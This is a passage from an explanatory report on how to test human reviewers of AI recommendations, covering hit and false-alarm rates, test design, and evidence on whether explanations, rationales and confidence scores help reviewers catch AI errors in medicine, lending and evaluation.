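The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. In the example, review does more good than harm when missing an error is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a false alarm (47.5 divided by 30). A breast screening service would easily pass that threshold if its reviewers checked the women the model had cleared, since a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall.

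Costs also change where the line should go. The best rule is to override when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, where

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

With equal costs and a 5% error rate, β is 19. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, β falls to 1.9 and the reviewer should override much more readily. The table shows results for the same reviewer, with d′ fixed at 1.9, as the threshold for overriding changes.

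| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed | Errors created | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 9.9% | 14 | 94 | 108 | 229 |
| 60% | 5% | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 248 |
| 46% | 2.3% | 27 | 22 | 49 | 292 |
| 27% | 0.6% | 36 | 6 | 42 | 369 |
| 0% (accepts everything) | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |

If a miss is counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion that leaves the fewest errors is the worst of the four for an active reviewer. An organisation therefore can't tell its reviewers how sceptical to be, or mark them on it, until it has decided how bad each kind of mistake is. Managers may not want to write down that one missed tumour is as bad as ten needless recalls, but any pass mark implies some such figure.

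The harm from each kind of error also depends on what the model recommended. When a screening model clears a woman, accepting a wrong recommendation means a missed cancer, and overriding a correct one means a needless recall. When the model recommends recall, the consequences are reversed. A reader should therefore be quicker to override a clearance than a recall, and a test should calculate the rates of both errors separately for each type of recommendation.

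### Scores that start from the reviewer's own answer

Many experiments record what people think before they see the AI's answer, which makes a different kind of score possible. Raees and Papangelis describe the most popular pair, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which they switch to the AI's answer;
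- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which they keep their own answer.

These scores exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so nobody gets credit for following advice that matched their initial view. The two scores have to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people given only lists of features, but lower relative self-reliance than people given no explanation. They may just have become more willing to defer, which a single combined score can hide. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and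 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

However, these scores require many test cases. If the model is right on 90% of cases and the reviewer on 80%, as in the earlier example, and their errors are unrelated, the reviewer starts out right and the model is wrong in only eight of 100 cases. A 100-case test would therefore base relative self-reliance on eight answers.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally to scoring people against the truth. If that same reviewer has no other information, they should defer to the model whenever the two disagree. In every 100 cases, they will then accept eight wrong recommendations over their own right answers. Each of these counts as over-reliance under the usual definition, although deferring was the best policy available.

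Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide any shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. They suggest that someone who misjudges how often the AI is right may only need to be told its accuracy, while someone who uses the evidence poorly may need better incentives or a better display. The method is attractive for research, but a tester needs to know how the evidence in each case relates to the truth to work out what the ideal decision-maker would do. Few hospitals or banks could work that out, and the hit and false-alarm rates are probably enough for appointing a reviewer.

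### Building the test

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that checklists may certify oversight that doesn't work. Instead of testing reviewers, an organisation could just check that they have attended a course on automation bias and that the software has a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum also admit that testing whether people catch errors takes money and expertise in running studies, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another.

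A test of this kind mixes deliberate errors with recommendations known to be right. The first difficulty is establishing which recommendations are right. In radiology, a biopsy or later scans can settle many cases. In lending, a default doesn't prove that approval was wrong, because some loans with a 3% risk of default do default. Errors that the reviewer can find by checking the file avoid this ambiguity, such as a score based on an income that doesn't match the payslip.

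The errors should resemble those the model really makes, so its log of past failures is the best source. They should also go in both directions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, which they attributed either to a colleague or to an AI. The work deserved 8 in some versions and 2 in others. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks ended up 22% further from the fair one if they believed an AI had given it. When it was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. A test containing only generous marks would have missed the teachers' deference to the AI. (Each teacher marked one exercise, with every answer already labelled right or wrong, so the size of the effect may not apply to harder work.)

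The test should include correct recommendations that look wrong, because otherwise a candidate can pass by rejecting whatever looks strange. For example, the model might rate a low-income applicant as safe because of large savings, or flag a faint, harmless-looking mark that turns out to be cancer.

A test that counts only the errors a reviewer catches can give a high score to one that also rejects many correct recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as reviewers on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Each task had a correct version and a version that broke one requirement, and the evidence was otherwise the same. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed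 account of how the assistant had checked its work.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a model that rejected a wrong recommendation correctly named the requirement the recommendation broke, which they call a "right-reason hit". Human candidates should have to name it too, since a correct override made for the wrong reason may be luck. Where there are more than two possible answers, they should also have to give the right one, because replacing a wrong dose with another wrong dose doesn't help the patient.

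#### How many items, and how many errors

Small tests give imprecise results. A candidate who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a measured hit rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. For a candidate who catches 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

False-alarm rates are harder still to test, because small differences matter. In the worked example, a false-alarm rate of 5% did harm and one of 0.6% did not. A candidate whose true rate is 5% has about a one-in-three chance of reviewing 20 correct recommendations without a false alarm. To show with 95% confidence that a candidate's rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 correct recommendations reviewed with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, again with no false alarms.

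A realistic error rate makes the test even longer. If the model errs on 5% of cases, a test with 20 errors needs 400 items. That would take nearly three hours at the pace of the screening readers, who spent about 25 seconds on an unmarked mammogram. If the model errs on 1% of cases, the test would need 2,000 items.

Making half the test items wrong is a shortcut that changes how people behave. Suppose a candidate does well on such a test, catching 80% of the errors and wrongly rejecting 17% of the correct items. If they behaved the same way at work, where the model was wrong 5% of the time, they would fix 40 errors per 1,000 cases and create about 160. Most people would probably become less willing to override the model once they saw how rare errors were, but the test can't measure how much less.

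Using two tests is a reasonable compromise. A test with many errors gives a fair estimate of d′, which should depend less on how common errors are. A longer test at the real error rate, or errors seeded into live work, then shows how readily the candidate challenges recommendations in practice. Neither will predict performance perfectly, since reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare.

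#### Scoring

A candidate who catches every error or rejects nothing has a rate of 100% or 0%, where z is infinite. The standard fix is to add 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate. A perfect score on 20 errors and 20 correct items then gives a d′ of about 4.

A single d′ can also hide a serious weakness. The screening readers who used an AI tool were poor at finding the cancers it missed, but pooling those cases with its false marks would have produced a merely mediocre average. The tester should report d′ separately for each important type of error, which again takes more items.

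Some of the test cases should come without a recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In their experiment, participants working with a reliable AI did no better than the AI alone. Once the AI became unreliable, they did better than the AI alone but worse than a person alone. To apply the second standard, the tester needs to know how the candidate performs unaided, which the cases without a recommendation show.

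### Tests in which the candidate may use AI

Some reviewers use a second AI to help them check the first. For example, a credit analyst might ask a chatbot whether a written rationale matches the file. Testing the analyst without the chatbot would leave out part of the job, but if the test allows the chatbot, it may do the checking for them.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out how to design such a test. They define a question's *AI floor* as the chance that someone passes it by the best strategy that takes little effort and no skill, such as pasting the task into the AI and submitting its reply. If the floor is c and a person has a probability F of being able to do the human part, their chance of passing is

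P = c + (1 − c) × F.

If guessing gets half the questions right, a reviewer who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones only 40% of the time will still answer 70% of the questions correctly. At the level of ability where the questions distinguish best between reviewers, the test also needs three times as many questions to be as precise as one where guessing doesn't help.

A model working alone can score very high on checking tasks. When Peh and colleagues gave a current commercial model a draft containing errors and the source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. If candidates are given a flawed rationale, the full file and a chatbot, the test may therefore measure only the chatbot's performance.

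Designers can estimate the floor before anyone sits the test by running no-skill strategies on the AI itself. Even if the AI fails every time, it takes 29 runs to show with 95% confidence that the floor is below 10%. Designers also have to try the cleverest no-skill strategies as well as the simplest. Ten of the 16 questions in the researchers' own bank resisted plain copying, but only three of those also resisted stronger strategies in every condition, such as passing each new message on to the AI.

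Their scoring matches the logic of signal detection. To pass, candidates have to both catch the errors and leave the correct content alone, including true statements that look surprising. An especially serious failure, such as leaking private data, also caps the result, however good the rest of the work is.

After submitting their work, candidates answer short questions about it with the AI switched off. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes what they submitted, even if the work was wrong. This separates people who made a mistake from people who don't know what they submitted. A reviewer might similarly be asked to explain, without the chatbot, which piece of evidence led to an override.

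Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a change of test, which means estimating every floor again. Small edits to a question can also matter. When they added six facts to one task's materials that made no difference to the human part, the AI's characteristic mistake dropped from nine runs in ten to four in ten. In ordinary tests of reviewers too, if an update changes the kinds of errors a model makes, a hit rate measured on the old errors may no longer be a good measure of how well a reviewer catches the new ones.

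The researchers work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI and have an interest in the success of the SIAA Standard, a commercial test the institute is developing on these principles. They acknowledge that much of the work is unfinished. In one trial, only one of 155 simulated copiers reached the passing standard, but all the evidence so far comes from simulations with a single model. The design team set the passing standard without an independent panel. The routine screen for new questions uses just five runs, which can show only that the floor is below 45%. No study has yet compared the test results with how well people do their jobs.

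The SIAA Standard also deliberately excludes job knowledge and gives candidates every fact they need. That makes sense for a general test of working with AI, but a bank that used it to choose reviewers would still have to find out whether they know enough about credit to recognise a bad score.

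## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A test that counts hits and false alarms can also show whether a change to the software makes reviewers better at catching errors. Suppliers increasingly advertise one such change, showing a recommendation with an *explanation*, which is information about why the model gave it. Regulators want explanations too, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). The hope is that reviewers who can see the model's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad.

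### Four kinds of explanation

Most experiments test one of four kinds:

- *Feature highlights* mark the parts of the input that counted most towards the answer. On a photograph of a mole this is usually a heat map. On a loan application it may be a list showing that three missed payments lowered the score and a steady job raised it.
- *Similar cases* are past examples that resemble the new one. A skin-disease program might show four photographs of confirmed melanomas next to the patient's mole.
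- *Counterfactuals* describe a small change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €4,000 less.
- *Written rationales* argue for the answer in ordinary language, such as a paragraph saying that a mole is probably a melanoma because its border is irregular and its colour uneven.

(A confidence score is different, because it says how likely an answer is to be right and not why the model gave it.)

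An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Heat maps and feature lists often come from a separate method that approximates the model's behaviour afterwards. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that a language model produces its recommendation and its written rationale by the same process of predicting likely text, so the rationale is a plausible story that fits the answer.

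### Two rival predictions

Suppose the heat map for a suspected melanoma highlights the ruler that a doctor laid beside the mole. A reviewer who sees this should realise that the model relied on the ruler, and look at the mole again. If explanations generally work like this, reviewers will override more of the wrong recommendations and no more of the right ones, so d′ will rise.

The rival prediction is that an explanation makes any answer more convincing. Reviewers would then override the model less often both when it is wrong (a lower hit rate) and when it is right (a lower false-alarm rate).

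Explanations may help reviewers avoid an AI's errors in some ways and lead them to accept those errors in others. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them feature explanations. They measured how often people abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI. The transparency that explanations brought was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, which were associated with more mistakes. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but could only measure the beliefs, so this causal account is less certain than the experiment's design might suggest.

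### The average effect is small

The broadest summary of the evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pools the results of 33 studies reported in 27 articles. In these studies, people made decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. The explanations were feature highlights, similar cases or counterfactuals. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learned in one could affect their decisions in the next.

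People given AI advice and an explanation did better than people with no help, with a standardised difference of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). Compared with people given the AI's advice alone, the difference was only 0.09 (about 7,700 participants), so most of the benefit came from the advice.

A standardised difference is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's scores vary. Suppose people who get AI advice without explanations average 75% correct, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An effect of 0.09 would raise the average to 75.9%, or about one more correct decision per 110. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person given explanations would score higher about 52.5% of the time. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

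| Explanations compared with AI advice alone | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature highlights | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

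Even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each study for *risk of bias*, the risk that flaws such as poor randomisation or selective reporting distorted its result. The 17 low-risk studies showed no significant effect, while the four high-risk studies showed the largest effect. Haag's ratings were fairly lenient, since a study could count as low risk if its only problem was that it had no published analysis plan.

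Feature highlights were the only type of explanation with a statistically significant effect, but the differences between types could easily be due to chance. The intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals include both modest benefit and modest harm. A buyer therefore can't use the meta-analysis to choose between a heat map and a set of similar cases.

The studies' results varied more than chance would explain, but when Haag removed the five most unusual results, most of that variation disappeared and the average barely moved, to 0.10. Explanations may work very well in a few settings, but there is little sign of a large group of studies in which they greatly improved accuracy.

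### How an average can hide harm

The meta-analysis doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. This matters because an explanation can make reviewers much worse at catching errors without lowering their overall accuracy.

Suppose a reviewer overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. With explanations on the screen, the same reviewer overrides 22% of the wrong ones and 8% of the right ones. Their d′ has fallen from about 1.0 to 0.6, so they have become worse at telling the two apart. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong:

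| Model's error rate | Extra right decisions per 1,000 | Extra wrong decisions per 1,000 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9 | +10 |
| 10% | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | −80 |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row. At a 10% error rate, an experiment that measured only accuracy would show that explanations made no difference. At 5%, it would show a small improvement, even though the reviewer catches barely half as many errors with explanations as without them. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the explanations do much more harm than good at that rate, because nine more missed errors far outweigh 19 fewer false alarms.

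An unchanged average can also hide the opposite pattern, in which reviewers catch more of the model's errors but reject more of its correct answers. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need to report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Experiments that separate right advice from wrong

In an influential early experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and people who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

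In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased; one, for example, was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray, which should have exposed a biased model by highlighting irrelevant areas.

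The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps may have prevented a little of the harm, but the interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment gives little support to either prediction. The heat maps were a poor safeguard, since clinicians who had them still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

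A heat map shows which part of an image a model relied on, but a model can rely on the right part and still reach the wrong conclusion. If the model classifies a melanoma as harmless, a heat map centred on the mole will only reassure the reviewer.

#### Written rationales

Haag's meta-analysis doesn't cover written rationales, which language models have made easy to produce. These seem more likely than heat maps to persuade, because they are arguments. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and most also saw a rationale in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

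None of the rationales detectably changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral rationale than with none, and much of the increase with rationales seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Extremely persuasive rationales produced less agreement than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but they did slow people down. Since neutral rationales raised agreement the most, a bank that asked its supplier for a more measured tone would not necessarily solve the problem.

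Medical students may be even more vulnerable. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students to diagnose cases with correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. After a misleading explanation, students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they would have had trouble knowing when to ask for help. Correct explanations may have had a benefit too small to detect with only 111 students. Still, a teaching hospital that gives its trainees AI explanations risks lowering their diagnostic accuracy, without evidence that the explanations help this group.

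More knowledge seems to help. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared members of the public with primary care doctors on photographs of skin conditions. The displays included the AI's prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heat map and a written rationale, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written rationales improved the public's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other displays did. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the AI's answer alone.

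The doctors resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with written rationales and by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rationales did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a reviewer decide when to get a second opinion.

An explanation can be wrong even when the recommendation is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Those who got correct advice with incorrect explanations did worse both while they had the AI's help and afterwards, when they worked alone. A wrong explanation may lead a reviewer to override a correct recommendation, and may also leave them with a false idea of what to look for in later cases.

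### The study of 228 evaluators

Lane and colleagues ran the most realistic test of written rationales so far with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, on its 2024 challenge for ideas to make health care more equal. Evaluators decided which of 48 real submissions should pass the first round. They worked without AI help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of these three conditions, assigned at random, and together they made 3,002 decisions.

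Of the study's 228 participants, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners, though Wright's news report describes them all as experienced evaluators. The study defined "expert" loosely, to include any employee, financial sponsor or reviewer affiliated with MIT Solve. The similar effects that Lane and colleagues found in both groups are therefore weaker evidence about specialist knowledge than they appear.

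Evaluators with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a submission. On objective criteria, which concern checkable facts, adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made no detectable difference to how often evaluators followed it. On subjective criteria, which are matters of opinion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. This suggests that the rationales influenced evaluators most when the recommendations were hardest to check.

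Following the AI more often did not lead to better decisions, according to the abstract for a November 2026 talk in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*. Measured against the judgements of an independent expert panel, recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more submissions that the panel would have passed. The researchers conclude that the rationales replaced the evaluators' own checking, so they corrected fewer mistakes by overriding the AI.

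The findings differ between versions of the paper, so it is best not to rely on the details. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both kinds of AI help improved on unaided evaluation, and adding rationales made no difference. In an earlier version, which used records of mouse movements, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to override them, particularly when the AI gave a rationale.

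These results are compatible if rationales reduce overrides on average but help the few people who read them critically. People who already doubted a recommendation may also have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to reject it. Every version reports that rationales increased compliance on at least some criteria, and none reports that they led to better decisions than the recommendation alone.

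The expert panel's verdict is another reason for caution, because it is an opinion about which ideas deserve a chance, and nobody yet knows which would have succeeded. A missed cancer is a much clearer error, but many of a loan officer's cases are more like judging the submissions than detecting cancer.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations have helped reviewers catch errors in some experiments, and the best account of why is based on the reviewer's effort. A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it with the help of the explanation, or do the task from scratch. If using the explanation takes as much work as doing the task from scratch, most people will accept the answer without checking it.

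Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, in a study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). An AI told online workers which exit a maze led to, and sometimes explained its answer. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. A picture showing the route running into a wall did reduce over-reliance, especially in the hardest mazes. The clearest version, which changed the colour of the route where it hit the wall, worked best. On easy mazes no explanation made a difference, because people could solve the maze themselves.

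The workers also relied on wrong answers less when they could earn a bonus for correct solutions. So a reviewer's incentives affect whether they use an explanation, and a daily quota that rewards speed could cancel out the benefit of a well-designed one.

Explanations are unusually helpful for checking maze solutions because anyone can see when a route crosses a wall, and one crossing proves the answer wrong. But a program that can change the route's colour at the wall could also reject the route automatically. Few medical or lending decisions have such a decisive test, and where one exists, automating it may be better than showing it to a reviewer.

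Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that knowing how the model reasoned is not enough. Fok and Weld also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This fits the disappointing average in Haag's meta-analysis, since a list of influential features rarely proves an answer right or wrong.

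Their argument also explains why some parts of a recommendation are easier to review than others. If a rationale lists three missed payments in 2023 and cites the page of the bank statement, a loan officer can check this in seconds. If the applicant made the payments, the officer has found an error. If not, the officer still can't tell from the explanation whether the applicant will repay the new loan, but may wrongly feel that they have checked the whole recommendation.

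An explanation may help a reviewer catch factual errors whether or not it describes the model's real reasoning. A reference to a bank statement, for example, is useful even if the model's score depended on something else. But a reviewer looking for discrimination needs to know what the score depended on, because an explanation could accurately cite the applicant's debts when the postcode determined the score.

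#### Evidence on both sides of the argument

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found one of the clearest benefits from written rationales. Their participants answered ten law school logic questions with help from an AI that was right on six. When shown only the AI's answer, participants agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and replaced it with the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With rationales written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

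The benefit of explanations on logic questions seems to fit the verifiability argument. These questions are written in words, so a reader can compare each step of the rationale with the passage and may notice where it goes wrong. The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. People with written rationales corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors on those puzzles, the lowest share of any group, though the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

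There were only 20 people in each group, so the logic result needs to be replicated. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of them may be misreported. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Explanations have another benefit that doesn't depend on checking the answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes experiments with 149 German estate agents, who predicted apartment prices, and 200 finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether loans would be repaid. Some first saw charts of how the AI generally weighed each factor. They then chose, case by case, whether to make the prediction themselves or hand it to the AI.

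People who had seen the charts judged their own ability more accurately and made better choices about when to delegate. The benefit appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made overconfident people less sure of themselves. For example, a loan officer who learns that the model gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client may start to doubt their own judgment of new clients.

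An overview of the model's logic may be a useful part of a reviewer's preparation, because reviewers also need to know their own limits. But its effect on overrides is still unknown, since the professionals decided whether to delegate before they saw any prediction and didn't have to find errors in one. The same loss of confidence could lead a reviewer to give up a correct objection.

### Testing an explanation before adopting it

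Results vary with the task and the reader, so an organisation should test an explanation on its own reviewers and cases before relying on it.

1. **Say which errors it should expose.** Take some real errors from the model's log and describe how a reviewer would use the explanation to spot each one. If nobody can, there is little reason to expect it to help.

2. **Use the explanations the software really produces.** Collect them for wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and include some right recommendations with bad explanations. A supplier's demonstration will probably contain only good explanations of right answers.

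3. **Compare it with the recommendation alone.** Comparing it with unaided work would give the explanation credit for the benefit of the advice. Show each case with the explanation to half of the reviewers and without it to the other half, then swap the groups for the next set of cases. This needs fewer reviewers than two separate groups, but habits from the first set may carry over to the second.

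4. **Add a dummy explanation.** On some cases, show a text of similar length that restates the recommendation confidently and gives no evidence. If it changes reviewers' decisions as much as the real explanation does, they are probably responding to the presence of a reason and not to its content.

5. **Count hits and false alarms separately.** Do this for each type of recommendation, since the evaluators at MIT Solve deferred mainly to rejections. The table shows how to read the result.

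| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Same or lower | The explanation helps reviewers find errors |
| Falls | Falls | It makes reviewers more willing to accept anything |
| Rises | Rises | It makes reviewers more suspicious of everything |
| Same | Same | It has no detectable effect on their decisions |

It also helps to calculate d′ for the second and third rows, because if it hasn't changed, the organisation could probably get the same result more cheaply by telling reviewers to override more or less often.

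6. **Don't rely on what reviewers say about it.** In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, explanations raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. It is more useful to record how long each review takes and whether reviewers open the evidence that the explanation cites. They may not open the explanation either, and the D^3 Institute at Harvard warns of organisations that offer explanations on paper and leave them unused in practice.

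7. **Set the size and the pass mark in advance.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 50% to 40%, a tester needs about 390 reviews of wrong recommendations with the explanation and 390 without. Twenty reviewers could provide roughly that many if each of them saw 20 errors under each condition. The true requirement may be higher, because reviews by the same person or of the same case are not independent. The organisation should also decide beforehand how large a drop in the hit rate it would accept in return for fewer false alarms.

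8. **Repeat the test when the explanations change.** A supplier that switches to a newer language model may leave every recommendation as it was and still make the wrong ones sound more convincing.

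## Whether uncertainty displays, warnings and forced pauses help

Software can also show how likely a recommendation is to be wrong. Few reviewers have time to check every case thoroughly, so an *uncertainty display* that picked out the doubtful ones would be useful even if it didn't show what might be wrong with them. An organisation can warn its reviewers that the software makes mistakes, or change the order of work so that they have to think about a case before they see the software's answer.

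### What a confidence score claims

A confidence score of 80% should mean that the recommendation has an 80% chance of being right. A tester can't check this from a single case, but can collect all the recommendations marked 80% and count how many were right. If about 80% were, and the other scores are similarly accurate, the model is *calibrated*. Many models aren't calibrated, and Li and Steyvers (2026) note in *Learning to Trust* that current AI systems are particularly prone to overconfidence. For example, only 75% of the recommendations marked 90% might be right.

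Even calibrated confidence scores may not help a reviewer decide which cases to check. If a model is right on 95% of cases and gives every case a score of 95%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish the cases it got wrong from the rest.

A score that varies may still send the reviewer to the wrong cases. Suppose a model checks 1,000 X-rays for fractures and gets 50 of them wrong:

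| Score | Cases | Errors | What the errors are like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 900 | 18 | Plain fractures near the edge of the image, which a radiologist would see at once |
| 68% | 100 | 32 | Faint lines that are as hard for a radiologist as for the model |

Both scores are accurate. A radiologist who relies on them will study the 100 doubtful images, where they will do no better than the model, and glance at the other 900. They may fix none of the 50 errors, although without the scores they might have caught all 18 of the obvious ones.

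A buyer can test whether a confidence display will point reviewers to the errors they can catch. Reviewers judge a sample of past cases the model got wrong, without seeing its output. The buyer then looks up the model's confidence scores for the cases the reviewers got right. If most of those scores were high, the display will steer reviewers away from errors they could catch.

### How people use scores and hedges

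People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated confidence score. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and how confident it was. The colours were equally common, so the score was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants were told whether the AI had supposedly been right. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and only 19% in the last ten. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of them never learned to adjust.

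Few reviewers get feedback this fast. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. A reviewer whose model is wrong in 1% of cases would need about 2,500 cases to see as many. The participants also had no evidence of their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether a score helps people weigh the AI's answer against their own judgment.

Results are mixed when people do have their own view. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested several displays on people planning meals for diabetes. Accuracy rose significantly among the 18 people who saw the AI's confidence next to their own, but not among the 18 who had to answer reflective questions from the AI. Groups this small provide weak evidence, especially when the result is that something doesn't work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that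 the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty score was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.6 when it was low). Explaining the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence. The effect of the score is small, but it suggests that a reviewer may be slightly less inclined to ask a colleague about a wrong recommendation if its score is high.

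The most accurate confidence score may not lead to the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people decided better when the researchers adjusted calibrated scores using prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities. But an adjusted score of 90% would no longer mean that nine in ten such recommendations are right, which could mislead a reviewer who had learned to take the numbers literally.

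Language models can also hedge in words, which are harder to check than numbers because one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A tester can still measure how reliable each phrase is by collecting the recommendations that contain it and counting how many were right.

Other features of the wording, such as length, may matter as much as the hedge. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments are only indirect evidence about hedges, but a "probably" in a long, fluent paragraph may have little effect on the reader.

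### A traffic light for doctors

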